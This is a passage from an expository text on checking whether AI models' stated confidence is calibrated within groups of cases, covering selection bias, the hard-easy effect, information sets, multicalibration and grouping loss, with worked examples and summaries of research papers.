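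The fix is to use the five runs only for labelling and to grade a fresh run. The table shows the results for this system and for the one in Example A, which also states 80% confidence on every question but gets 65% of hard questions and 95% of easy ones right.

| System and label | Right in the same five runs | Right in a fresh run |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated system, "hard" | 55% | 80% |
| Calibrated system, other questions | 89% | 80% |
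| Example A, "hard" | 50% | 66% |
| Example A, other questions | 93% | 86% |

The two systems look similar when graded on the same runs used to label the questions, with gaps of 34 and 43 points between the groups. On fresh runs, the calibrated system's gap disappears and Example A's is 20 points. Example A's gap is smaller than the true difference of 30 points because five runs are too few to label questions reliably, and 214 of the 500 hard questions do not get the label.

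Fresh runs remove only the luck that changes from one run to the next. Suppose a system predicts the winners of matches and always picks the favourite with 80% confidence. Favourites win 80% of the time, so the system is calibrated. But all five runs give the same answer, and so does the fresh sixth run. The matches labelled hard are therefore the upsets, and the fresh run gets every one of them wrong. Here the evaluator has to define difficulty from something known before kick-off, such as the gap between the teams in the league table.

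A short calculation shows why that works. Let x be everything known about a case when the system states its confidence p, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. If p is correct given x, then Y − p averages zero at every x. Let g(x) be 1 for cases in the group and 0 for the others. Then

E[(Y − p) × g(x)] = E[g(x) × E(Y − p | x)] = 0,

so the group's average confidence matches its accuracy. The first step takes g outside the inner average, which is allowed only because g depends on x alone. If membership in the group depends on Y, the guarantee is gone.

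Grouping cases by the true answer can also sort them by whether the system was right. Suppose a system calls 100 statements true with 80% confidence, and 80 of them are true. It is right about all the true statements and wrong about all the false ones, so a breakdown by the true answer would show 20 points of underconfidence in the first group and 80 points of overconfidence in the second, even though the system is calibrated. Separating real portraits from generated ones in a detection test causes the same problem. The evaluator can safely group by the system's own answer, "real" or "generated", because the system gives that answer before anyone grades it.

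Searching for badly calibrated groups can also produce false alarms. If a system is perfectly calibrated at 80% on every topic and an evaluator checks 40 topics with 50 answers each, the worst topic will typically look about 12 percentage points overconfident by chance. An evaluator who finds such a topic should test it again on new questions before reporting it.

### The dispute over the hard-easy effect in people

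Psychologists argued for years about how much of the hard-easy effect came from mistakes of this kind. Two lines of research seemed to contradict each other. Studies that examined people's stated probabilities at each level of objective probability generally found underconfidence, while studies that examined the share of right answers at each level of stated probability generally found overconfidence. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data by changing the method of analysis. A model in which people report a true judgment plus random error also produced both results.

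Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, turned to the hard-easy effect itself and identified three ways in which it can arise without any bias in how people think:

- Observed accuracy enters the analysis twice, as the measure of difficulty and as part of the overconfidence score (confidence minus accuracy). A set of questions on which people happened to do badly looks both harder and more overconfident. This is the five-run mistake again, with whole tests in place of single questions.
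- People choosing between two answers state 50% to 100%. Near either end of that scale, random errors in reporting confidence can go only one way.
- Confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated, so confidence varies too little as accuracy changes.

To avoid using the same accuracy scores to measure both difficulty and overconfidence, they split the questions in each of 17 data sets from their own laboratory into two parts, one for each measure. They took this method from Klayman and colleagues. Before the correction, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After it, the drop was 4.2 points. When they also corrected for the ends of the scale, the drop was only 2.0 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They advise caution about this last figure because each correction adds its own assumptions.

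Their split uses different questions for the two parts, not just different runs, so it would also work for the football matches. An evaluator could use one set of cup matches to measure how hard cup matches are and another set to test calibration.

Juslin and colleagues also found that overconfidence depends on how the questions are chosen. They compared 95 sets of questions that researchers had selected in unspecified or non-random ways with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all large German cities. People's average confidence was 73% for both kinds, but they got 64% of the selected questions right and 72% of the random ones. Even among hard sets matched at 65% accuracy, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 points for random ones. So calibration on a "hard" group full of trick questions may be a poor guide to calibration on the hard questions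 that users ask.

Harvey (1997) disputed this account, arguing that some overconfidence remains even when researchers select questions better, and that those who explain it as a regression effect are mostly describing a different phenomenon from the one psychologists set out to explain.

Merkle later showed how little the effect reveals about a judge. Take a judge whose confidence equals the true probability on every single question. On a short test, the judge's score d equals average confidence f plus some luck ε, so overconfidence, f − d, equals −ε. Lucky tests look easy and underconfident, and unlucky ones look hard and overconfident. The slope of overconfidence on score is then

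−Var(ε) / Var(d),

which is the share of the variation in scores that is due to luck. Merkle's tests all draw their questions from one pool, so that share is large. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, it is 0.89, and a perfect judge shows a steep hard-easy effect.

The same formula applies to the language models that Michael and colleagues tested, which were most overconfident on the question sets with the lowest scores. Across those six sets, overconfidence fell by about 5.4 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. The smallest set had 86 questions, so luck accounts for a variance of at most 0.25/86 = 0.003, out of a total variance of 0.035 in the sets' scores. Luck could therefore explain a fall of at most 0.8 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy, about a seventh of the observed fall.

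Imperfect correlation may well explain much of the rest, and Michael and colleagues favour that explanation. This would make the effect much less interesting to a psychologist looking for a flaw in human reasoning, but no less important to a user. Juslin and colleagues accept that an effect of this third kind will appear again on new questions, and a clerk who trusts a stated confidence of 95% on an unusual policy is misled whether the cause is bias or noise.

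### The forecaster's dilemma

With numerical forecasts, people most often select cases by outcome when the outcome is extreme. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the trial as one of many cases in which the public judged forecasters only after a disaster. If nobody checks the forecasts for quiet years, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy.

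Their simulation shows how far this can distort a comparison. Each outcome is a predictable part plus random noise with twice the variance. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part. The unconditional forecaster always states the long-run distribution. The extremist also knows the predictable part, but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, highest 5% of outcomes |
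|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Anyone who looked only at the extreme outcomes would choose the extremist over a better forecaster. This reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because a good forecaster can then predict the extreme ones too. Lerch and colleagues conclude that conditioning on outcomes "ought to be avoided", while grouping by the forecast is safe.

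Grouping cases by outcome can mislead even when the outcomes are ordinary. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes a supermarket that wants to know whether its forecasts are as good for fast-selling products as for slow-selling ones. Grouping products by the number sold can make good forecasts look biased, though many practitioners would do it because sales seem more real than forecasts. Every product that sold nothing that day had a forecast above zero, so that group looks over-forecast however good the forecasts were. Products with very high sales tend to look under-forecast. Tichy recommends grouping products by predicted sales and comparing each group's average prediction with its average sales. *QuantSightBench* broke down coverage by the size of the true answer, but could have used the size of the model's median forecast instead.

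Users have good reason to care about extreme outcomes, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) describes a sound way to check forecasts of them. The evaluator first uses all the cases, including those below a high threshold, to compare how often outcomes exceed the threshold with the average probability the forecasts gave to exceeding it. Then, for the cases that exceeded the threshold, the evaluator checks the size of the excess against the forecast's own distribution for values above the threshold. This second step selects cases by their outcome, but applying the same selection to the forecast removes the bias.

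Both steps are necessary because a forecast can get the frequency of extreme events right and their severity wrong, or the reverse. The extremist fails the first step because, with the threshold at 1.64, its forecasts assign an average probability of about 80% to an event that happens 5% of the time.

### Whose information counts

A group can be fixed before the outcome and still seem unfair to the system, if the system could not have known which group a case belonged to. To discuss this precisely, statisticians use the idea of an information set, which is everything that a given party knows about the case. In the definition that Gneiting and Resin use, a forecast F is ideal relative to an information set A if

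F(y) = P(Y ≤ y | A) for every y.

For a stated probability, this means p = P(right | A), where A is the information set. Example A's 80% is ideal relative to an empty information set, but it is the wrong probability in every case once the information set includes difficulty.

Suppose the insurance company's policies come in two wordings and two types, and the four combinations are equally common. The table shows how often the system's answers are right.

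| | Standard policy | Unusual policy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wording | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Unclear wording | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Average | 85% | 65% | 75% |

A system that uses only a policy's wording states 85% confidence for clear policies and 65% for unclear ones, which is ideal relative to that information. An evaluator who knows only the type of policy finds that the system's confidence averages 75% for both types, while its accuracy is 85% on standard policies and 65% on unusual ones. If the system used only the type and the evaluator knew only the wording, the evaluator would find the same mismatch between clear and unclear policies. Tsyplakov (2015), in *Theoretical Guidelines for a Partially Informed Forecast Examiner*, makes the general point that calibration is ambiguous until someone specifies the information set.

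A better system would use both features and state 95%, 75% or 55%. An evaluator who knows only the type would estimate an 85% chance of a right answer for any standard policy. The system would never state 85%, yet its stated confidence would be correct every time. An evaluator who knows less than the system should therefore not judge it against their own best estimate. Outside examiners of a central bank's inflation forecast are in the same position, because the forecast may draw on unpublished data.

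Tsyplakov's solution is to let the forecast itself count as part of the evaluator's information. If the evaluator knows Ψ, the condition for a stated probability is

p = P(right | Ψ, p).

Tsyplakov calls this conditional auto-calibration. The evaluator groups cases by both policy type and stated confidence, then checks, for example, that answers about standard policies given at 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. The better system passes, and Tsyplakov proves that a forecast which is ideal relative to a larger information set always passes this test for an evaluator who knows only part of that set. The system that used only the wording fails, because its answers at 85% confidence are right 95% of the time for standard policies and 75% of the time for unusual ones.

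Blaming the system for such a failure can be unfair. Tsyplakov writes that an evaluator may judge a forecaster's rationality only by information known to have been available to that forecaster. If nobody gave the system the policy type, it did as well as it could. The failure is a useful warning whoever is at fault, because the clerk can see the policy type and allow for it.

The distinction matters mainly because it determines the next step. If the system lacked the policy type, the company can add it to the prompt and test again. If the system had the policy type but didn't use it, the developer has a fault to fix. Language models seldom lack information about a question's topic, language or wording, since these are in the prompt. They may not have information about events after their training data ends, or about whether a particular office sends them only its most unusual policies.

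### Comparing the candidates

The table sets out the conditions an evaluator is most likely to consider for a language model.

| Condition | Reason to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, measured in advance | Tests for the hard-easy effect directly | People and models find different things hard |
| Topic | Users can see it, and many work within one topic | The boundaries are partly arbitrary |
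| Language | Users can see it, and calibration can differ widely between languages | Graded questions are scarce in many languages |
| Question length | Exact and free to measure | Means different things in different tasks |
| Rarity of the subject | A model has read less about rare subjects | Requires an outside estimate, such as a count of web pages |
| Features of the written reasoning | Can separate two answers to the same question | May change with the prompt or model version |
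| Time | Facts change after training ends | Tempts evaluators to define periods in hindsight |
| Stated confidence | Always available | Cannot separate cases that share a number |

Every conditional check should include stated confidence, for the reason Tsyplakov gives, along with at least one other variable. Conditioning on stated confidence alone gives the ordinary reliability diagram, which Example A passes.

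An evaluator who groups questions by length should do so within a single type of task. A program can measure length without any judgment, but a question may be long because it contains a complicated puzzle or because it includes a passage with the answer in it. The law-school puzzles and the reading questions that Michael and colleagues used both came with introductory text, and the models did far worse on the puzzles.

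Written reasoning is promising because its length, the number of searches, and whether the model changed its answer along the way may show where the model struggled. These features meet the rule on outcomes as long as the person or program recording them has not seen the grade. If the model states its confidence before reasoning, it could not have used the reasoning to set that confidence, so a failure is a warning but not grounds for blame.

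Hindsight can bias the choice of which time periods to test separately. An evaluator can fairly separate questions about events before and after a model's training cutoff, or compare one month with the next. Choosing a period such as "the crisis" is unfair if people gave it that name because forecasts failed in it.

No list of conditions to test separately will be complete. In *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, Tsyplakov (2011) constructs a series in which each value almost determines the next, but by a rule so scrambled that the values look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A forecaster who states that distribution every time passes the usual PIT tests, including those for links between successive values. Dividing the cases by whether the previous value was high or low would not help, because the rule scrambles values within each half. Someone who knew the rule could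 forecast far more precisely. Tsyplakov notes that comparing the two forecasters' average scores would reveal the difference at once. If a rival system scores much better on the same cases, the evaluator has probably missed a condition that matters.

### Measuring difficulty

Evaluators most want to separate cases by difficulty, but difficulty is also the hardest condition to define. Michael and colleagues describe three earlier approaches, which rely on human intuition, a language model as judge, or changes in how much context the question provides. They object that each depends on the subjective view of the annotator, the model or the question writer. Most of these approaches also sort questions into a few coarse levels.

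Human ratings still have one advantage for certification, because a clerk who can tell an unusual policy from a standard one before seeing the answer can also do so in daily use and act on the result. The raters should not see the correct answers, since a question can look easy once its answer is known. Their ratings may also be a poor guide to which questions are hard for a model, since a question can be easy for one model and hard for another, as with the logic puzzles.

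Ratings by a model are cheaper, but a model may judge difficulty badly, as *Wrong and More Confident* found with economics problems. An evaluator can check either kind of rating by seeing whether accuracy falls as rated difficulty rises. If it doesn't, the ratings haven't separated hard cases from easy ones, and similar calibration in every group doesn't show that the system is equally well calibrated on both.

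Grouping questions by other models' accuracy can let the outcome affect the grouping, even though it seems more objective. In the football example, other models also pick the favourite, so the matches they get wrong are the upsets, and a calibrated system would look badly overconfident on them. For questions with settled answers, the other models' results can exist before the tested system answers, so using them is less clearly a mistake. But a user with a new question has no answer key and cannot tell which group it belongs to. Grouping by agreement between models avoids both problems, because it needs no answer key and a user can check it by asking a second model.

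LifeEval, the life-expectancy test, derives difficulty from the chance that the best possible guess is right, so it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion or any model's answers. The resulting scale is continuous instead of having a few coarse levels.

However, such a ceiling measures only the uncertainty that no amount of knowledge could remove. The best possible answer to a factual question is always right, so by this measure a question about an obscure medieval treaty has a difficulty of zero, the same as one about the capital of France. The ceiling suits games of chance, forecasts with well-measured base rates, and other tasks with known probabilities. For questions about tax rules or insurance policies, the evaluator has to rely instead on ratings, agreement between models, or accuracy on separate questions of the same kind.

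For the insurance office, a reasonable plan would start by grouping answers by both policy type and whether the stated confidence is at least 95%. A clerk who has not seen the model's answer would judge the policy type. If the office also handles policies in a second language, the evaluator should split by language next. Each further split leaves fewer answers per group, so the evaluator should choose the few splits that a clerk could act on and write them down before anyone grades the answers.

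## Testing stated probabilities group by group

Suppose the insurance office follows that plan. A clerk labels each policy as standard or unusual, the system answers 1,000 questions, and an expert grades the answers. The evaluator then computes the signed mean gap for each type of policy and each range of stated confidence. The table shows invented results.

| Policy | Stated confidence | Answers | Mean stated | Share right | Gap (points) |
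|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Below 95% | 300 | 80% | 88% | −8 |
| Standard | 95% or above | 400 | 97% | 99% | −2 |
| Unusual | Below 95% | 200 | 80% | 68% | +12 |
| Unusual | 95% or above | 100 | 97% | 89% | +8 |

Across both types of policy, 400 of the 500 answers with stated confidence below 95% are right (80%), as are 485 of the 500 at 95% or above (97%). These shares exactly match the stated confidence, so the pooled reliability diagram lies on the diagonal. In separate diagrams, the standard policies lie above the diagonal and the unusual ones below it. Clerks who skip the manual check at 95% or above expect 3 errors in every 100 answers, but on unusual policies they get 11.

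The evaluator should report all four gaps with their signs, because averaging them brings the original problem back. If the groups don't overlap and together cover every case, then

Σ (n_g / N) × (p_g − a_g) = p − a,

where n_g is the number of cases in group g, p_g their average stated probability and a_g the share that were right. The right-hand side is the pooled mean gap. In the table, the weighted average of the four gaps is exactly zero.

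The average absolute gap is 6.4 points, which shows that something is wrong but not which policies are affected or whether their stated probabilities are too high or too low. The direction matters to the clerk because overconfidence lets errors through, while underconfidence only causes unnecessary checks. An average can also hide a large gap in a small group. If 2% of cases have a gap of 40 points, they add only 0.8 points to the average.

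The table also splits each group by stated confidence, because errors can cancel within a group too. If all of Example B's questions belonged to one topic, that topic's overall gap would be zero.

### Multicalibration

A system that passes this test at every confidence level, for many groups that may overlap, is multicalibrated. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in a paper on fairness, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They imagine a lender that serves a community where most people are unlikely to repay a loan. The lender's algorithm focuses on other applicants and gives everyone in this community the same low probability of repaying. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the algorithm passes a check on the community as a whole, but reliable borrowers there still can't get loans.

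Their remedy is to require calibration in every sufficiently large group that a simple computation could pick out from the data, such as any combination of four attributes. Let f(X) be the probability stated for case X, let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and let g(X) be 1 if the case belongs to group g. Multicalibration requires

E[Y − v | f(X) = v, g(X) = 1] = 0

for every group g on the list and every stated probability v. If the only group on the list is "all cases", this reduces to auto-calibration.

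No real system meets the condition exactly. A common measure of how far a group falls short is its average squared gap,

K(g) = Σᵥ P(f(X) = v | g(X) = 1) × (v − a(v, g))²,

where a(v, g) is the share of right answers among the group's cases stated at v. A system is multicalibrated to within α if K(g) is at most α / P(g(X) = 1) for every group.

This tolerance is looser for smaller groups. With α = 0.001, it allows a typical gap of 10 points in a group that contains 10% of cases, and 32 points in a group that contains 1%. A certificate that reports only α therefore provides little information about rare kinds of policy. K also has no sign, so a report should include the signed gaps as well.

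Researchers usually make a system multicalibrated by correcting its stated probabilities afterwards with a greedy algorithm:

1. For every combination of a group and a stated probability, multiply the squared gap by the share of all cases that fall in that combination.
2. Find the combination with the largest product.
3. Replace the stated probability for those cases with their observed share of right answers.
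4. Repeat until every group is within the tolerance.

Each replacement lowers the system's Brier score by exactly the product from step 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The score can't fall below zero, so the algorithm eventually stops.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example with three equally common questions. Question 1 always gets a right answer, and questions 2 and 3 never do. Questions 1 and 3 form one group, and question 2 forms the other.

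| Question | True probability | Stated at first | Corrected with two groups | Corrected with a third group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With α = 0.2, the products for each group must add up to at most 0.2. For question 2, the product is ⅓ × 0.9² = 0.27. Questions 1 and 3 both have a stated probability of 0.2, and one of the two answers is right, so their product is ⅔ × (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.06. The algorithm resets the stated probability for question 2 to zero and stops.

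Question 1 is still underconfident by 80 points. This error passes the test because question 3, in the same group, is overconfident by 20 points, which reduces the group's average gap to 30 points. If the evaluator adds a third group that contains only question 1, the product for that group is ⅓ × 0.8² = 0.213. This exceeds the tolerance, so the algorithm resets the stated probability for question 1 to 1.

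A stricter tolerance would not have solved the problem. With α = 0.05 and the original two groups, the algorithm resets questions 1 and 3 to 0.5, their combined rate. Both groups are then perfectly calibrated, but the stated probability is 50 points too low for question 1 and 50 points too high for question 3.

### Errors that cancel within a topic

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. Their example of cancelling errors is a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals. Prompts don't come with attributes like those on a loan application, so the researchers created groups either by clustering prompts with similar meanings or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerned mathematics.

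They tested the corrections on confidence scores from four old models and checked the results by exam subject. On law questions, the typical gap was roughly 36 points before any correction. It fell to 22 points when they replaced the scores in each bin with the pooled share of right answers, and to 9 points with their best multicalibration method. But a smooth correction curve fitted to the pool, without groups, reduced it to 10 points. For these models, much of the improvement on law questions came from a better curve and not from the groups.

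Fedorova and colleagues asked which calibration errors remain uncorrected when questions are grouped by topic. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that writes out its reasoning, on two multiple-choice exams (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and two benchmarks that ask for short factual answers (TriviaQA and PopQA). In a separate call, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False" as its confidence, so their results may not hold for stated confidence.

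For each benchmark, they clustered the questions into topics, which produced 39 topics for MMLU. They also wrote ten yes-or-no questions about the model's reasoning, such as whether the model expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier claim, or seriously considered more than one answer. A different model, Gemma4-31B, answered these ten questions after reading only the reasoning, without seeing the correct answer or the grade.

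After correcting the scores by topic, Fedorova and colleagues looked at new answers about computer security with confidence between 70% and 80%. The topic seemed well calibrated until they split the answers by one of the reasoning questions. The counts in the table follow from the percentages they report.

| Computer-security answers scored 70–80% | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap (points) |
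|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning weighed several plausible answers | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% | +25.6 |
| All others | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% | −14.2 |
| Together | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% | +1.4 |

A user who trusts the score of about 76% would expect 8 errors among the 34 answers in the first row, but there were 17. With so few answers, chance could move the observed accuracy of 50% by about 17 points either way, which is less than the gap of about 26 points between score and accuracy. Gaps of this size may not be typical, though, because Fedorova and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, and it covers only one of 39 topics and one of ten reasoning questions.

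Their results for whole benchmarks are stronger evidence. The table gives the Brier score on questions that played no part in fitting the corrections.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Pooled | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
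| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups cut the Brier score by between 4.5% (PopQA) and 15.0% (MMLU-Pro). Calibration within topics stayed about as good on average. The reasoning groups alone did better than the topic groups alone on three of the four benchmarks.

Correcting scores by reasoning group also improved calibration within topics, even though the correction used no information about topic. Fedorova and colleagues found a likely reason in six MMLU topics. In all six, a pooled correction left scores too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not. Because the topics shared this error, the same group-based correction could reduce it in each of them.

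The method requires only a stable relationship between features of the written reasoning and errors in the score. The reasoning doesn't have to be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Groups based on cruder features, such as the length of the reasoning and the frequency of words like "perhaps" and "however", also improved on topic groups on all four benchmarks, but by less. When the researchers applied the method to detecting unsafe responses, the Brier score fell from 0.107 to 0.102, but calibration in the worst topic deteriorated.

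Grouping by topic was meant to stop errors from cancelling across the pool, but they still cancelled within computer security. They could cancel again among the 34 answers whose reasoning weighed several possibilities, since some of those answers may have had a good reason for the final choice while others were guesses. Small gaps in every group tested rule out large average errors in those groups, but each group could still contain large errors in opposite directions.

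### How much variation a stated number hides

Even without a list of groups, an evaluator can estimate how much the true probabilities vary among cases that share a stated number. Let S be the stated probability, C the share of right answers among all cases stated at S, and Q the true probability for a particular case given everything known about it. The expected Brier score then has three parts:

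E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The cross terms disappear because the mean of Y for each case is Q, and the mean of Q among cases with the same stated probability is C. The term E[(S − C)²] is the calibration loss, which recalibration can remove. The term E[(C − Q)²] is the grouping loss, the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same stated probability. The last term, E[Q(1 − Q)], is uncertainty that no forecaster with the same information could avoid.

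In Example A, S and C are both 0.80, and Q is 0.95 for easy questions and 0.65 for hard ones. The three parts are

- calibration loss: (0.80 − 0.80)² = 0
- grouping loss: ½ × 0.15² + ½ × 0.15² = 0.0225
- unavoidable loss: ½ × 0.95 × 0.05 + ½ × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.1375

They add up to a Brier score of 0.16. A system that really has an 80% chance of getting each answer right also scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so neither the Brier score nor the marginal checks can distinguish the two systems.

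Since nobody can observe Q, nobody can compute the grouping loss directly. In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound instead. If R is any way of dividing cases into regions, the law of total variance gives

Var(Q | S) = Var(E[Q | S, R] | S) + E[Var(Q | S, R) | S].

The first term on the right is the variation between regions. An evaluator can estimate it, because E[Q | S, R] is the expected share of correct answers in a region at a given stated probability. The other term is the variation within regions, which the evaluator can't observe but which can't be negative. The variation between regions is therefore never larger than the full grouping loss.

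The procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the cases into bins by stated probability, for instance 15 of them.
2. In each bin, use half of the cases to fit a decision tree, which divides them by their features into regions with different shares of right answers.
3. Put the other half through the tree, and calculate the share of right answers in each region.
4. Calculate the variance of these shares around the share for the whole bin.
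5. Subtract the part of the variance that comes from chance and the part that comes from putting slightly different stated probabilities in the same bin.

The split in step 2 keeps the tree from counting the same luck twice, as fresh runs did for difficulty labels. If every answer has a true 80% chance of being right and each region has 20 cases, luck alone gives the regions' shares of right answers a variance of about 0.8 × 0.2 / 20 = 0.008. Without the correction for chance in step 5, a system with no grouping loss would therefore appear to have over a third as much as Example A.

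The grouping loss can be high even when the estimate is low. Suppose a tree in Example A splits the questions into one region that is 80% hard and another that is 80% easy. The shares of right answers are then 71% and 89%, and their variance is 0.09² = 0.0081. The evaluator would detect only 36% of the true loss of 0.0225. If the features carried no information about difficulty, the estimate would be near zero.

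Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss on a test set of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects. One classifier, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated after recalibration but still strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. The researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those in the training data.

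The pattern was similar for BART, an older language model used to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic. After fine-tuning on five topics, it showed grouping loss on five new topics but no detectable grouping loss on the original five. A system may therefore show no hidden variation when tested on familiar material, yet have plenty on unfamiliar cases. Recalibration left the grouping loss in place for both the image classifiers and BART.

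Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, extended the method to models that write their own answers. They asked around 10,000 questions each about birth dates, company founders and composers, and measured a subject's popularity by how many other Wikipedia pages mentioned it. They scored Mistral-7B's confidence in its answers about birth dates by how consistently the model repeated an answer. The pooled reliability curve was close to the diagonal, but calibration was worse for less popular people. Calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for Indian and Chinese people.

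They also tested confidence that the models stated as a number. On the composer questions, ordinary recalibration removed more than 99.9% of Mistral-7B's calibration loss but only about 4% of its estimated grouping loss. When they used a tree to divide the questions into eight groups and recalibrated each group separately, the estimated grouping loss fell by 91%. On open-ended questions, recalibrating by group did no better than ordinary recalibration, perhaps because the groups captured little of what made an answer reliable.

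### Searching for groups nobody named

The tree in this work used the model's internal representation of each question, which most outside evaluators can't see. These evaluators can still search through observable features, such as a question's length, topic and language. One option, from *Multiaccuracy* (2018), is to train a second program, called an auditor, to predict the system's errors from the features of each case. If the auditor can also predict errors on fresh cases, the errors follow a pattern, and the cases with the largest predicted errors form a group that should be examined more closely.

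Another approach generates many groups at random and reports the worst one. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) start with all cases, choose a feature at random, and keep only the cases on one side of its median. They repeat this until the group would become too small, and record every group. To measure each group's miscalibration, they sort its n cases by stated probability and keep a running total of outcome minus stated probability, divided by n. The Kuiper statistic is the distance between the highest and lowest points of this total. It equals the largest total error over any range of stated probabilities, so it requires no bins.

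They then divide each group's statistic by the amount of noise expected if the stated probabilities were correct. For stated probabilities Sⱼ, with every case weighted equally, this is

σ = √(Σ Sⱼ(1 − Sⱼ)) / n.

For the 500 hard questions in Example A, the running total ends at −0.15 and σ is √(0.16 / 500) = 0.018, so the statistic is more than 8 times σ.

Guy and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted which of 10,680 Californian households owned a tablet computer. After pooled recalibration, the statistic for all households was 0.0138, slightly less than the 0.0144 expected from chance, so the model passed the marginal check. But among as many as 1,000 random groups, the worst had a statistic 4.5 times its noise. Chance would rarely produce a ratio that high, even across 1,000 groups, though the calculation is less reliable for very small groups.

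The worst group may not mean much to a user. In this case, its definition combined the language spoken, the sexes of the householders, whether the survey had filled in a missing answer about having a telephone, and two of the survey's sampling weights. An evaluator who finds such a group knows that the stated probabilities are flawed, but may not be able to give users a useful warning.

Dividing by the noise is essential. Guy and colleagues calculated the largest statistic without the division on a larger sample covering all of California. It rose from 0.41 before recalibration to 0.53 afterwards, although calibration had improved by every other measure. Without the division, the statistic mostly reflected luck in the smallest groups.

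### When correcting for groups does harm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an algorithm can make any set of predictions multicalibrated, meaning calibrated within each of many groups, without making them less accurate. With a limited number of graded cases, however, the algorithm may adjust stated probabilities to match chance results in small groups, which makes new predictions worse.

Detommaso and colleagues saw this on all six of their datasets, where the basic greedy algorithm had a worse Brier score on average than replacing the scores in each bin with the pooled share of right answers. On questions about common misconceptions, the greedy algorithm scored 0.305 and pooled binning scored 0.204. They reduced the problem by adjusting larger sets of cases at once, fitting a curve instead of a constant, and stopping when a correction applied to too few cases or no longer helped on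 separate data. With these changes, the algorithm matched or beat pooled binning on nearly every dataset, but never by more than about 3%.

Adding a group can also make the stated probabilities less accurate, even without sampling error. In another three-question example from Fedorova and colleagues, the true probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.6, and the stated ones are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains questions 1 and 2, the greedy algorithm corrects both and leaves question 3 at 0.2. If the evaluator adds a group containing all three questions, again with α = 0.2, the largest product belongs to questions 1 and 3 together, so the algorithm resets both to their average true probability, 0.8. Question 2 is already at 0.8, so all three questions now have the same stated probability, and the remaining gaps are small enough for the algorithm to stop. The average squared distance from the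 true probabilities is 0.24, compared with 0.05 without the extra group.

Correction for groups is sometimes unnecessary. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) compared methods on tabular data, images and text, using models that ranged from decision trees to fine-tuned language models. Models that were calibrated without correction tended to be fairly well multicalibrated too, and ordinary recalibration sometimes produced multicalibration. This suggests that, for the groups they tested, passing a pooled calibration check is often less misleading than the worst cases imply. The results are weaker evidence about groups they did not test, such as those based on a model's reasoning.

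Correction requires the developer to set aside graded cases that could have gone into training. Citing evidence from Hansen and colleagues that a simple pooled method sometimes gives better multicalibration, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, ask whether this is worthwhile. They trace part of the difficulty to the usual algorithms, which round predictions into bins at every iteration and correct each bin separately, so a poor bin width does more damage as the iterations continue. They analyse an alternative that gives each iteration the previous prediction as an extra input and rounds only once, at the end. They acknowledge that this does not remove the burden of rounding, because the model learned at each iteration has to be more complex.

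Correction seems to work best with plenty of data. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a method of this kind that Meta has used on hundreds of models. It requires a list of features but no predefined groups. In live comparisons on 27 models, it significantly outperformed a standard pooled correction on 24. An evaluator with only a few hundred graded answers about insurance policies would usually do better to report the gaps than to correct them.

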